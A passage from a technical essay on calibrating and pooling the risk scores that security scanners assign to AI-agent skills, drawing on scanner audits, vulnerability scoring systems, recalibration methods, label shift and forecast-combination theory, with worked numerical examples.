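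To see how many flags were false alarms, Holzbauer and colleagues sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had rated high-risk. A language model then checked parts of the GitHub project around each skill, because a command that looks alarming on its own may make sense in a project whose documentation and code serve the same purpose. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

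This does not prove that 99.5% of the flags were wrong. The test mainly checked whether the surrounding project looked legitimate, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign, but that result is still compatible with up to about 15% of the projects being malicious.

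### An audit with human labels

Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked scanners against human judgement in *After the Party*. They started with 61,990 ClawHub listings from June 2026 that had results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analyser and one based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 listings (38%), and all three flagged only 446.

Two reviewers then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and settled disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it showed a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader standard than malice. Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample to represent the pool of 276 skills it came from. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from their rates.

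| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of other skills it flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 18.7% | 3.3 |
| Static analyser | 21.7% | 4.6% | 4.7 |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 1.6 |

Every scanner made many errors by this standard. The best one missed 39% of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed, so three clean results were weak reassurance.

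The audit is small, and its pool is unusual. It includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, because the reviewers had to judge the same files the scanners had checked. The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag, and Xiong and Zhang don't claim that their results hold for the whole registry. The reviewers' standard also puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage, since it scans for malware and the reviewers looked for anything that deserved a second look.

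### Four ways to score a vulnerability

Scores for software vulnerabilities have been around for longer, and their makers have been clearer about what each one measures.

| System | What it tries to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that would do | 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | The chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days | A probability |
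| SSVC | What an organisation should do about the flaw | Track, Track*, Attend or Act |
| Microsoft's Exploitability Index | How likely exploitation is for flaws that Microsoft's updates address | 0 to 3 |

SSVC reaches its recommendation through a decision tree. In the version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the recommendation depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how badly it would affect the organisation's mission and the public. Microsoft's index runs in the opposite direction to the other systems, from 0 for "exploitation detected" to 3 for "exploitation unlikely".

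Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an "Exploitability Index" on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The index is a neural-network tool that two of the researchers had built, not Microsoft's index of the same name. Its scale runs from 0 to 10, with 10 the most dangerous.

The researchers found almost no agreement among the four systems. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. These lists are inexact, since CVSS had so many ties that its "top 20" contained 198 flaws.

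The near-zero kappas also come partly from the method. For pairs without SSVC, the researchers cut each scale into ten bins of equal width and counted two scores as agreeing only if they fell in the same bin. But EPSS gives most flaws a very low probability, while CVSS gave more than half of these a score of 7 or higher. Two systems could rank all 600 flaws in the same order and still have a kappa of zero, if one kept its scores below 0.1 out of 1 and the other above 7 out of 10. When the researchers compared rankings instead, they found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS.

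Koscinski and colleagues also looked at 13 of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7 or higher. EPSS put nine below 10% and one above, and had no score for the other three. They treat these results as a failure of EPSS, but the evidence is weak. CVSS gave high scores to most flaws, exploited or not. And if attackers exploit about 2% of flaws, even a well-calibrated forecaster will give low probabilities to many of the exploited ones.

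*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared how scoring systems ranked 659 records of flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and found more agreement between some of them. EPSS had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin score that also concerns exploitation (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). Both generally correlated only moderately with CVSS. One would expect this pattern if much of the disagreement arises because the systems measure different things.

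One reason for caution is that some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin. Another is that EPSS and IronMiner both use public information about exploits, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. SSVC correlated weakly with the other systems, but 621 of the 659 records had the same SSVC result, so there was little variation to correlate. Hellsten and colleagues also mistakenly describe the index in the 2025 study as Microsoft's, and an agent that made the same mistake would read the scale backwards.

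### Similar order, different labels

Two scores can rank items similarly and still lead to different decisions. Hellsten and colleagues had 113 records scored under both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS. The subscores for ease of exploitation had a rank correlation of 0.86, but they averaged 8.26 in version 2, where the maximum is 10, and 2.89 in version 3, where the maximum is about 3.9.

The overall scores under CVSS versions 2 and 3, which both run up to 10, differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also labels a score of 9.5 as High under version 2 but Critical under version 3.

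*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) reports a similar effect with risk scores for whole agents. It uses a standard file to list what an agent may do, including its tools, memory, credentials and need for human approval. Two formulas with different weights then turn the file into a risk score. Across 13 open-source agents, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. When the scores were sorted into five labels, such as Moderate and High, the formulas gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%).

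A rank correlation doesn't depend on where the cut-offs are. If one formula gave every agent ten points more than the other, the correlation would be 1, but any agent whose lower score was less than ten points below a cut-off would get two different labels. Formulas from unrelated producers would probably agree less than these two, which come from the same researchers. The correlation is also imprecise with so few agents, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

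### Low agreement between good scanners

Jaccard overlap and kappa both depend on how common malicious skills are, so low agreement doesn't show that scanners are bad. For example, if two scanners each catch 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent, they will score low on both measures when malicious skills are rare.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Jaccard overlap | Kappa |
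|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.16% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The scanners are equally good in every row. When malicious skills are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom fall on the same skill. A kappa of 0.05 could therefore come from two useful scanners on a mostly clean registry or from two useless ones. High agreement doesn't prove that scanners are useful either, because scanners that rely on the same data can make the same mistakes.

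In the running example, producer A scores skill 1 at 0.80 out of 1, and producer B scores it at 35 out of 100. The agent can't tell from the scores alone why they disagree. One of the producers may be wrong, A may be scoring what the skill could do while B looks for known malware, or B may have set its scale on a registry with very few malicious skills.

### Reference labels built from the scanners

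Checking which scanner is right requires a reference verdict, and an automated reference can be circular. The model that produces ClawHub's verdicts receives VirusTotal's report as input. If it labeled a skill malicious whenever VirusTotal did, VirusTotal would appear to have correctly flagged those skills even if all of them were harmless. The 72.8% match between VirusTotal's flags and the malicious verdicts may therefore partly measure how much the model relies on VirusTotal.

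A VirusTotal flag had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 against Xiong and Zhang's human labels, compared with about ten against ClawHub's malicious verdicts. Circularity or the reviewers' broader standard could explain the difference, but we can't tell from these two studies how much each contributes.

Koc and colleagues also warn that SkillSpector and the final verdict both rely on language models, which may share biases, so the two could make the same error even if the verdict model was never given SkillSpector's report. The researchers call the verdicts a "silver standard" because they come from the registry's automated review rather than from human reviewers. An agent that used such verdicts as its record of outcomes would tend to overrate the scanners that the registry already trusts.

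## Turning one producer's score into a probability

An agent with a reliable record of outcomes can use recalibration to convert a producer's new scores into calibrated probabilities. It first collects skills that the producer has scored and whose outcomes the agent knows. It then fits a map from score to probability on some of these skills and tests the map on the rest, because a map can fit chance patterns in the data it was learned from.

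In the running example, suppose the agent has a record of 10,000 skills, of which 200 (2%) were malicious. Producer B gave a score of 35 to 60 of the malicious skills and 980 of the 9,800 benign ones. Of the 1,040 skills with that score, 5.8% were malicious, so a 35 from B means a 5.8% probability that the skill is malicious. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. B gave a 35 to 30% of malicious skills and 10% of benign ones, so the ratio is 3, and the odds that the skill is malicious rise from 1:49 to 3:49, which is a probability of 5.8%.

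| Score | Share of malicious skills with it | Share of benign skills with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.80 | 40% | 5% | 8 | 14.0% |
| B: 35 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 5.8% |
| C: 7.2 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2.0% |
| A: 0.10 | Same as benign | Same as malicious | 1 | 2.0% |

These probabilities differ greatly from the raw scores. A's score of 0.80 corresponds to a 14% probability that the skill is malicious. C gives 7.2 out of 10 to benign skills just as often as to malicious ones, so that score leaves the agent with the base rate, even though it looks worse than B's 35 out of 100.

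### Four ways to fit the map

Most producers use many different scores, and a record may contain only a few skills at each one. The agent then has to use evidence from neighbouring scores too, and the usual methods differ in how they do this. The table below applies four of them to an invented record from a scanner that scores skills from 0 to 100. The record contains 1,000 skills in each score band.

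| Score band | Malicious skills | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 20–39 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.60 |
| 40–59 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.40 |
| 60–79 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 80–100 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 2.6 |

**Binning** divides the number of malicious skills in a score band by the total number of skills in that band. It assumes nothing about the shape of the map from scores to probabilities, but it gives scores of 20 and 39 the same probability and then jumps at 40. It also needs a lot of data when malicious skills are rare. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, uses at least ten items per bin. At a 2% base rate, a bin of ten has an 82% chance of containing no malicious skills, which would make its estimate 0%. Even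 with 1,000 skills in a bin, an estimate of 2% is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way.

**Isotonic regression** finds the map from score to probability that best fits the outcomes, by squared error, among all maps that never fall as the score rises. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the skills by score and starts with each skill as its own group, with a value of 1 if it was malicious and 0 if it wasn't. Wherever a group has a lower average than the group just below it in score, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined average. It repeats this until the averages never fall as the score rises. In the table, it merges the second and third bands because the average falls from 1.2% to 0.8%.

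Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of risk, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. It is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If the highest-scoring skill in the record happens to be malicious, isotonic regression assigns a 100% probability to every later skill that scores as high. Scores can also get the order of risk wrong. SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious than of the others, so isotonic regression on those flags would return the base rate for every skill.

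**Platt scaling** fits a straight line to the log-odds:

log-odds of malice = β + α × score

The agent picks the α and β that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For the table, α is about 0.030 and β about −5.72, so every ten extra points multiply the odds by 1.35. Platt scaling estimates only these two numbers, so it can work with less data than the other methods, and it never returns exactly 0% or 100%. Its weakness is its fixed shape, which suits scores with an S-shaped distortion. Some machine-learning methods produce that distortion, but others distort scores differently. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes, which treats every clue as independent, pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In the table, Platt scaling gives the middle band 1.5% when the recorded rate is 0.8%, but that band has only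 eight malicious skills, so the gap could be chance.

**The likelihood-ratio method** estimates a likelihood ratio for each score instead of a probability. Forensic scientists use it to report the strength of evidence without first having to judge how likely a suspect is to be guilty. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues, 2025) used it to work out what a phone's owner had been doing. The model first scored each minute of phone data, for instance as driving or running, and a logistic curve turned the score into a probability. Converting that probability to odds and dividing by the odds of the two activities in the training data gave a likelihood ratio, which was useful for 167 of the 171 pairs of activities tested.

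The map from score to ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, as *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) points out, so the record can have any mix of good and bad skills. An agent could take malicious skills from a malware collection and benign ones from a marketplace, as long as both resemble the skills it will meet. If half the record is malicious, the prior log-odds are zero and logistic regression returns the log of the ratio directly. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) assumes equal proportions for this reason.

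The method fails where there is little data. A score that appears on two malicious skills and no benign ones gets an infinite ratio, which would outweigh all other evidence. McCarthy and colleagues therefore cap their ratios in regions with few data points.

The small number of malicious skills on record is usually what limits the precision of the ratio. With 200 malicious and 9,800 benign skills on record, B's ratio of 3 could plausibly be from 2.4 to 3.7, which puts the probability between 4.7% and 7.1%. With 50 malicious skills and the same number of benign ones, the range for the ratio widens to between 2.0 and 4.6.

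### Testing the map on new skills

The map needs to be tested on skills that weren't used to fit it, and a random split may not be enough. McCarthy and colleagues put each participant's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the validation set, so that the system couldn't score well by recognising a person's habits. Near-copies from one malware campaign likewise need to stay on the same side of the split, or the test will make the map look more accurate than it is.

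Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, argue for judging a recalibration map by how much it lowers the Brier score on held-out items, not by calibration error alone. They compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. Smooth maps generally beat binning, which often reduced the measured calibration error but made the Brier score worse. For yes-or-no outcomes, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of the original probabilities and two close relatives. Platt scaling applied to the probabilities themselves did worse than no recalibration on one large set of experiments.

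*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports less favorable results for Platt scaling. The study tested five methods on 21 kinds of model and measured log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Platt scaling improved log-loss in 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a similar method with one more parameter, improved it in 67.1%. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly raised the log-loss. This is consistent with its tendency to return 0% and 100%, since log-loss penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily than the Brier score does. Part of the harm may have come from training the recalibrated models on less data, which was necessary to leave some for fitting the map.

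Both studies mostly concern models that had already learned to predict the outcome, so it was reasonable to consider leaving their probabilities alone. A scanner that adds up points using hand-set weights hasn't learned to predict the outcome, so I expect recalibration to help it much more, though neither study tested one.

Testing the map also takes a lot of data. B's score of 35 appears on 10.4% of skills, so 4,800 held-out skills include about 500 with that score. If the map's probability of 5.8% is right, about 29 of those should be malicious, but any count from 19 to 39 would be consistent with it.

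### Taking the map to another marketplace

Suppose the agent moves to a marketplace where 0.5% of skills are malicious. Among 10,000 skills, 50 are malicious and 9,950 are benign. If B gives a score of 35 to the same share of each group as before, 15 malicious skills and 995 benign ones get that score, so a skill scored 35 now has a 1.5% probability of being malicious. The old map would still return 5.8%, almost four times the correct value. Binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all have this problem, because each builds the base rate of its training record into the map.

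The correction is simple in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

For B's 35, this is 3/49 × (1/199)/(1/49), or 3/199, which is 1.5%. In log-odds, the agent subtracts 1.40 from every value on the old map. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, gives the equivalent formula for probabilities, with p for the old base rate and q for the new one:

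new probability = (q/p) × old / [(q/p) × old + ((1−q)/(1−p)) × (1 − old)]

Credit-risk managers have long used the odds formula to adjust estimated default rates to a new portfolio. Simply multiplying each probability by a constant can produce probabilities above 100%. If the base rate of malice rose tenfold to 20%, as in the ClawHub campaign, multiplying A's 14% by ten would give 140%, whereas the odds formula gives 67%.

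The formula assumes that only the mix of malicious and benign skills changes between populations, which statisticians call label shift. Carrying a likelihood ratio from one population to another requires the same assumption. Tasche stresses that without an assumption of this kind, the new base rate doesn't determine the new probabilities, since many different maps from scores to probabilities would average out to the same base rate.

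A marketplace that screens its own listings can easily break the assumption. Suppose it removes two-thirds of the malicious skills that B would have scored at 35, and nothing else. Of the original 10,000 skills, 20 malicious and 980 benign ones with a score of 35 remain, so a skill with that score now has a 2.0% probability of being malicious. The formula would have given 4.7%, because the base rate has fallen only to 1.6%. B's score has become less informative because the marketplace already acted on much of the same evidence. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) describes this problem in online advertising, where earlier selection stages decide which candidates are scored, and recommends calibrating a score where it is used instead of where it is produced.

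An agent can also estimate the new base rate from the scores alone, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) does under the same assumption. In the example, the share of skills with a 35 from B should be 10% plus 20% of the base rate, which is 10.4% in the first marketplace and 10.1% in the second. The agent would need roughly 40,000 skills to tell those shares apart. An error of half a percentage point in the 10% figure would also shift the estimated base rate by about 2.5 points, more than the base rate itself. For rare events, a small audit by people is probably a safer source for the base rate.

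### What recalibration cannot repair

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split a forecaster's expected Brier score into three parts. Let S be the stated probability for an item, C the share of bad outcomes among all items with that S, and Q the probability given all the features of the item that the forecaster could have used. Then:

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

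The first part is the reliability error, which a perfect recalibration map reduces to zero. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when items with different risks get the same score. The third is the uncertainty that remains even with full use of the features.

In their example, half the items have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, but the forecaster gives every item 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the reliability error is zero. The grouping loss is 0.16 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. As with the earlier forecaster that gave every skill 2%, relabelling the scores can't separate the high-risk items from the low-risk ones, because they all have the same score.

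Chen and colleagues' scanner has a grouping loss of this kind. It missed every skill that destroyed files with ordinary shell commands, so some of those skills have the same low scores as harmless ones. Recalibration can find the average risk of the skills that share a score, but it can't pick out the destructive ones. Producer C's 7.2 is similar because the skills that receive it are malicious and benign in the same proportions the agent started with.

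Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also ran a simulation with known true probabilities. Recalibration removed nearly all of the reliability error but barely changed the grouping loss. A model that also used a second feature had a much lower grouping loss, while rounding the scores to a few values increased it. Rounding is common in hand-built scores, and Ustun and Rudin warn that it can damage calibration in ways that are hard to fix afterwards.

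The formula describes the best possible map, which an agent with limited data won't have. On a set of German credit records, the same researchers fitted smooth, never-decreasing maps to the scores of several models. Log-loss improved from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression but worsened from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest. An agent that can't show an improvement on held-out data should use a simpler map or collect more outcomes.

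Because of grouping loss, a calibrated probability can also be wrong for the skills a particular agent uses. B's 5.8%, for example, is an average over every kind of skill that scores 35. The highest-scoring skills in Chen and colleagues' survey were mostly legitimate security tools, so an agent that installs many such tools would need a separate record for them.

### Outcomes only for the skills it allowed

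So far we have assumed that the agent knows the outcome for every skill in its record. In practice, it learns what a skill does by installing it, so it never finds out whether a blocked skill would have caused harm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In medicine, a version of it called verification bias arises when only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a disease get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of that bias back to 1983.

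Suppose the agent has blocked every skill that A scored at 0.80 and allowed the rest. Of the original 10,000 skills, it blocked 570 and has outcomes only for the other 9,430, of which 120 (1.3%) were malicious. That rate is lower than the true base rate of 2%. Worse, the agent has no outcomes for skills that A scored at 0.80, the score it most needs to check. If A is wrong about those skills, the agent will keep blocking them and never learn of the mistake.

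The ratios for other producers can change as well. If A and B tend to catch the same malicious skills, blocking on A's score removes many of the malicious skills that B scored highly, which makes B look less useful than it is. If their scores are independent within each group, B's ratio does not change.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the model accepts only one group, all the outcomes observed there are good, and the model's confidence therefore rises to the maximum allowed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) instead calculates the range of risks consistent with the available outcomes. In the example, the overall share of malicious skills could be from 1.2%, if all 570 blocked skills were harmless, to 6.9%, if all were malicious.

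Lenders have tried to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid from the behaviour of accepted ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that, in tests, this practice worked only under narrow conditions. For automated trading on crypto exchanges, the paper instead proposes following up rejected trades and measuring what happened. An agent could similarly run a random sample of blocked skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real data to steal, and give each one extra weight in the record. Sampling one in twenty of the 570 blocked skills would yield about 28, of which perhaps four would be malicious, so the estimate would take a while to become useful. Some malicious skills may also behave well in a sandbox and be mislabelled as safe.

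### Slow and disputed outcomes

A malicious skill may go unnoticed for months, so an agent that counts every skill with no reported problems as benign will underestimate the risk. Suppose that people have discovered only half of the 200 malicious skills, and that a skill's score didn't affect whether it was discovered. The agent would then count 30 malicious skills among the 1,040 that B scored at 35, or 2.9% instead of 5.8%. B's likelihood ratio would only fall from 3 to about 2.9, because the undiscovered skills are few compared with the thousands of benign ones they are counted with. An agent that learns outcomes slowly is therefore better off using likelihood ratios and estimating the base rate separately. It can also leave out skills that are too new to judge, but it will then react later to new kinds of attack.

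This protection disappears if some malicious skills are discovered sooner than others. If B detects known malware, and people also report known malware first, B will look better in the early record than it is.

Wrong labels distort the ratio more. If reviewers mistakenly label 1% of the benign skills as malicious, they add 98 false cases to the 200 real ones. A's ratio for a score of 0.80 then falls from 8 to 5.7, and B's for a score of 35 falls from 3 to 2.3. Labels can also be disputed because reviewers define "malicious" differently. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers, for example, flagged anything that deserved a second look. The agent has to choose one definition before it builds the record. If some cases are still disputed, it can fit the map twice, labelling them malicious the first time and benign the second. If both maps lead to the same decision about a skill, the dispute doesn't matter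 for that skill.

### Producers who change their scores

A map from scores to probabilities is valid only for the scanner version that produced the scores in the record, and producers may update their scanners without telling anyone. Tracking how often each score appears is an easy way to look for such updates, but a shift may also mean that the skills being scanned have changed. The fall in VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub, for example, could have either cause.

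The agent would be able to separate the two causes by keeping a fixed set of old skills, say a few hundred whose files never change, and submitting them to each producer every week. If a producer's scores for these skills change, the producer has changed something, and the agent knows this without waiting for new outcomes. This works only if the producer rescans the files each time instead of returning stored results.

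If the new scores rank the fixed set in the same order as before, the producer may only have changed its scale. The agent can then translate each new score into the old one that held the same rank, and keep its map for now. If the order has changed, the old scores are no longer valid, though the outcomes still are. The agent can recover much of its record if it kept the files and the producer is willing to score them again; otherwise it has to start over with that producer.

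### Aligning scores without outcomes

Many agents will have plenty of scores but no outcomes. Several methods put such scores on a common scale, and their users sometimes call this calibration, but none of these methods produces probabilities.

The simplest method is standardising, in which the agent subtracts a producer's mean score from each of its scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. This stops a producer with a 0-to-100 scale from outweighing one with a 0-to-1 scale. It assumes that the producers scored similar skills, and that the same standardised distance above the mean indicates the same danger for every producer. The second assumption is hard to justify. Suppose A's 0.80 and C's 7.2 both lie 1.5 standard deviations above their producers' means. Standardising makes them equal, but the probabilities estimated from outcomes are 14% for A's score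 and 2% for C's.

Percentile matching aligns the whole distribution, not just its mean and spread, by giving each of C's scores the value that A's score has at the same percentile. If A's map from scores to probabilities is known, applying it to C's matched scores would be right only if C ranked skills as well as A does. The method makes more sense for two versions of one scanner, such as when an update changes the scale.

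*Align Before You Combine* (2026) doesn't require similar samples. It builds a set of synthetic items that cover every combination of a few features at several levels, runs every scorer on all of them, and uses each scorer's mean and standard deviation on that set to standardise its later scores. Four features at five levels make 625 items. Because the set stays fixed, an item's standardised score doesn't change when the mix of real items does. The table shows how well the combined scores ranked items in three datasets, measured by rank correlation for house prices and wine quality and by AUC for breast cancer.

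| Method | House prices | Breast cancer | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 0.859 | 0.957 | 0.192 |
| Best single scorer | 0.815 | 0.971 | 0.476 |
| Average of ranks | 0.905 | 0.984 | 0.549 |
| Standardised on the real sample | 0.908 | 0.983 | 0.546 |
| Standardised on the reference set | 0.890 | 0.984 | 0.556 |

Aligning the scores clearly beat averaging them raw, especially for wine, where the raw average was much worse than the best single scorer. The reference set added little over ordinary standardising and did slightly worse on house prices. Its main benefit is stability. These figures all measure ranking, so they don't show that the same aligned score means the same risk everywhere.

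The method also assumes that each feature either always raises the danger or always lowers it, which is doubtful for skills. An agent could build test skills with more and more suspicious commands, but a penetration-testing kit contains many such commands and is usually harmless. The agent would also have to be able to submit made-up skills to every producer.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons in place of outcomes. Reviewers judge which of two items ranks higher, and a statistical model combines their answers into one ranking, giving more weight to reviewers it estimates to be reliable. The method then changes a program's scores as little as possible so that they don't contradict this ranking. If reviewers rank three skills from safest to most dangerous and a scanner scores them 20, 60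 and 40 in that order, the adjusted scores are 20, 50 and 50.

The adjustment again uses isotonic regression, but with a human ranking in place of outcomes. In the researchers' experiments, the adjusted scores were more accurate than either the people or the program alone. The method assumes that the human ranking is mostly right and that the program's scale is worth keeping. Xie and colleagues define calibration as agreement with the ranking, not with observed frequencies. If the scanner had published scores twice as large, the method would have returned 40, 100 and 100 for the same three skills.

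## Pooling several probabilities into one

After recalibrating the scores, the agent in the running example has three probabilities for each skill, all for the same event and starting from the same 2% base rate. For skill 1, they are 14.0% from producer A, 5.8% from B and 2.0% from C. For skill 2, they are 2.0%, 5.8% and 2.0%. Pooling means combining several probabilities for one event into a single probability. The common pooling rules give very different answers for skill 1 because they make different assumptions about how the producers' evidence overlaps.

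| Rule | What the agent computes | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Mean of the probabilities | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Median | Middle probability | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Log-odds mean | Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Bayesian product | Base-rate odds times every likelihood ratio | 32.9% | 5.8% |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | Linear pool, then a fitted curve | 18.8% | 4.8% |

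The last row uses invented settings for the curve. In practice the agent would learn them from outcomes.

### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted mean:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with positive weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, skill 1 gets (14.0% + 5.8% + 2.0%)/3, or 7.3%. This method is correct if exactly one producer has the right probability, the agent can't tell which, and each weight is the chance that it is that producer. The result always lies between the lowest and highest inputs, and producers whose scores carry no information pull it towards the base rate. C is one of these. Without C, the result for skill 1 would be 9.9%, and with five more producers like C it would be 4.0%.

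Plain averages still have a good record. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed over fifty years of research and found that equal weights are hard to beat, even for methods that estimate each forecaster's accuracy. One reason is that equal weights aren't estimated from data, so chance patterns in a short record can't affect them. Most of that research concerns forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, so it is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

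Using the median assumes that most producers are roughly right. One faulty or dishonest producer out of three can't move it outside the range of the other two. But the median doesn't reflect how extreme the outer figures are. Skill 1 would still get 5.8% if A had reported 99%, and skill 2 gets 2.0%, as if B had found nothing. Wang and colleagues report little consensus on whether the mean or the median works better.

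The log-odds mean averages on the log-odds scale, where L₁ is the log-odds of p₁ and so on:

pooled log-odds = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

For skill 1, the three log-odds are −1.81, −2.79 and −3.89. Their mean is −2.83, which converts back to 5.6%. As Neyman explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this is the probability a single expert would reach with evidence of the group's average strength. Averaging log-odds suits producers who have all seen much the same evidence.

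Very low probabilities influence the log-odds mean far more than the linear pool, which can be an advantage. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed 49.98%, while the log-odds mean gives it 94.6%, which is much closer to what the two experts jointly know.

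The same property is dangerous if a producer states low probabilities carelessly. If C had given skill 1 a probability of 0.01% instead of 2.0%, the linear pool would fall only to 6.6%, but the log-odds mean would fall to 1.0%, half the base rate. A single 0% makes the log-odds mean 0% regardless of the other probabilities, unless one of them is 100%. Since isotonic regression can return exactly 0%, an agent that combines its outputs by log-odds mean should set a minimum above 0% for each probability.

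### Adding up the evidence

The Bayesian product combines the evidence in full instead of averaging it:

pooled odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B × likelihood ratio of C

For skill 1, the odds are 1/49 × 8 × 3 × 1 = 24/49, a probability of 32.9%. C's ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, so adding more producers like C would not dilute the result.

The agent has to multiply likelihood ratios here, not the odds that each producer's probability implies. Those odds already include the base rate, so multiplying the three producers' odds would count it three times and give skill 1 a probability of 0.02%. An agent that receives only probabilities must first divide each producer's odds by the base-rate odds that the producer used.

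The product is exact if the producers' scores are conditionally independent, meaning that among malicious skills, and separately among benign ones, knowing A's score doesn't help predict B's or C's. In the agent's record of 10,000 skills, one would then expect about 4.8 malicious skills and 9.8 benign ones to have the same three scores as skill 1. The malicious share is 4.8 out of 14.6, or 32.9%.

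Conditional independence requires more than separate evidence. Neyman describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip and then forecast a new one. An expert who has seen heads should forecast a 2/3 chance of heads. If both experts saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips and both came up heads, it is 3/4. Any average of the two forecasts gives 2/3, which is too low when the experts saw different flips.

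The Bayesian product also misses the correct answer of 3/4. Each sighting of heads has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the product gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. This is too high because both flips depend on the same unknown bias, so they remain correlated even once we know how the new flip lands. Two scanners that inspect different files of a skill could have the same problem if both react to a coding style that malware authors favour.

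### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that a weighted average of calibrated probabilities is not calibrated unless the forecasters always agree. The pooled probabilities stay too close to the base rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the analysis from yes-or-no events to forecasts of any quantity.

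The yes-or-no case has a short proof. Let y be 1 for a malicious skill and 0 for a benign one. Let p and q be two calibrated probabilities that a skill is malicious, let m be their mean, and let avg be the average over all skills.

1. Among the skills that a calibrated forecaster gives probability p, a share p are malicious. It follows that avg(y × p) = avg(p²), and likewise for q.
2. Since m is half of p plus half of q, avg(y × m) = ½ avg(p²) + ½ avg(q²).
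3. By ordinary algebra, ½p² + ½q² = m² + ¼(p − q)². So avg(y × m) = avg(m²) + ¼ avg((p − q)²).
4. If m were calibrated, step 1 would apply to it too, and avg(y × m) would equal avg(m²). That is possible only if p and q are always equal.

The leftover term also shows the direction of the error. The mean of m is the base rate, b. Among corrections that move m along a straight line, the one with the lowest Brier score is:

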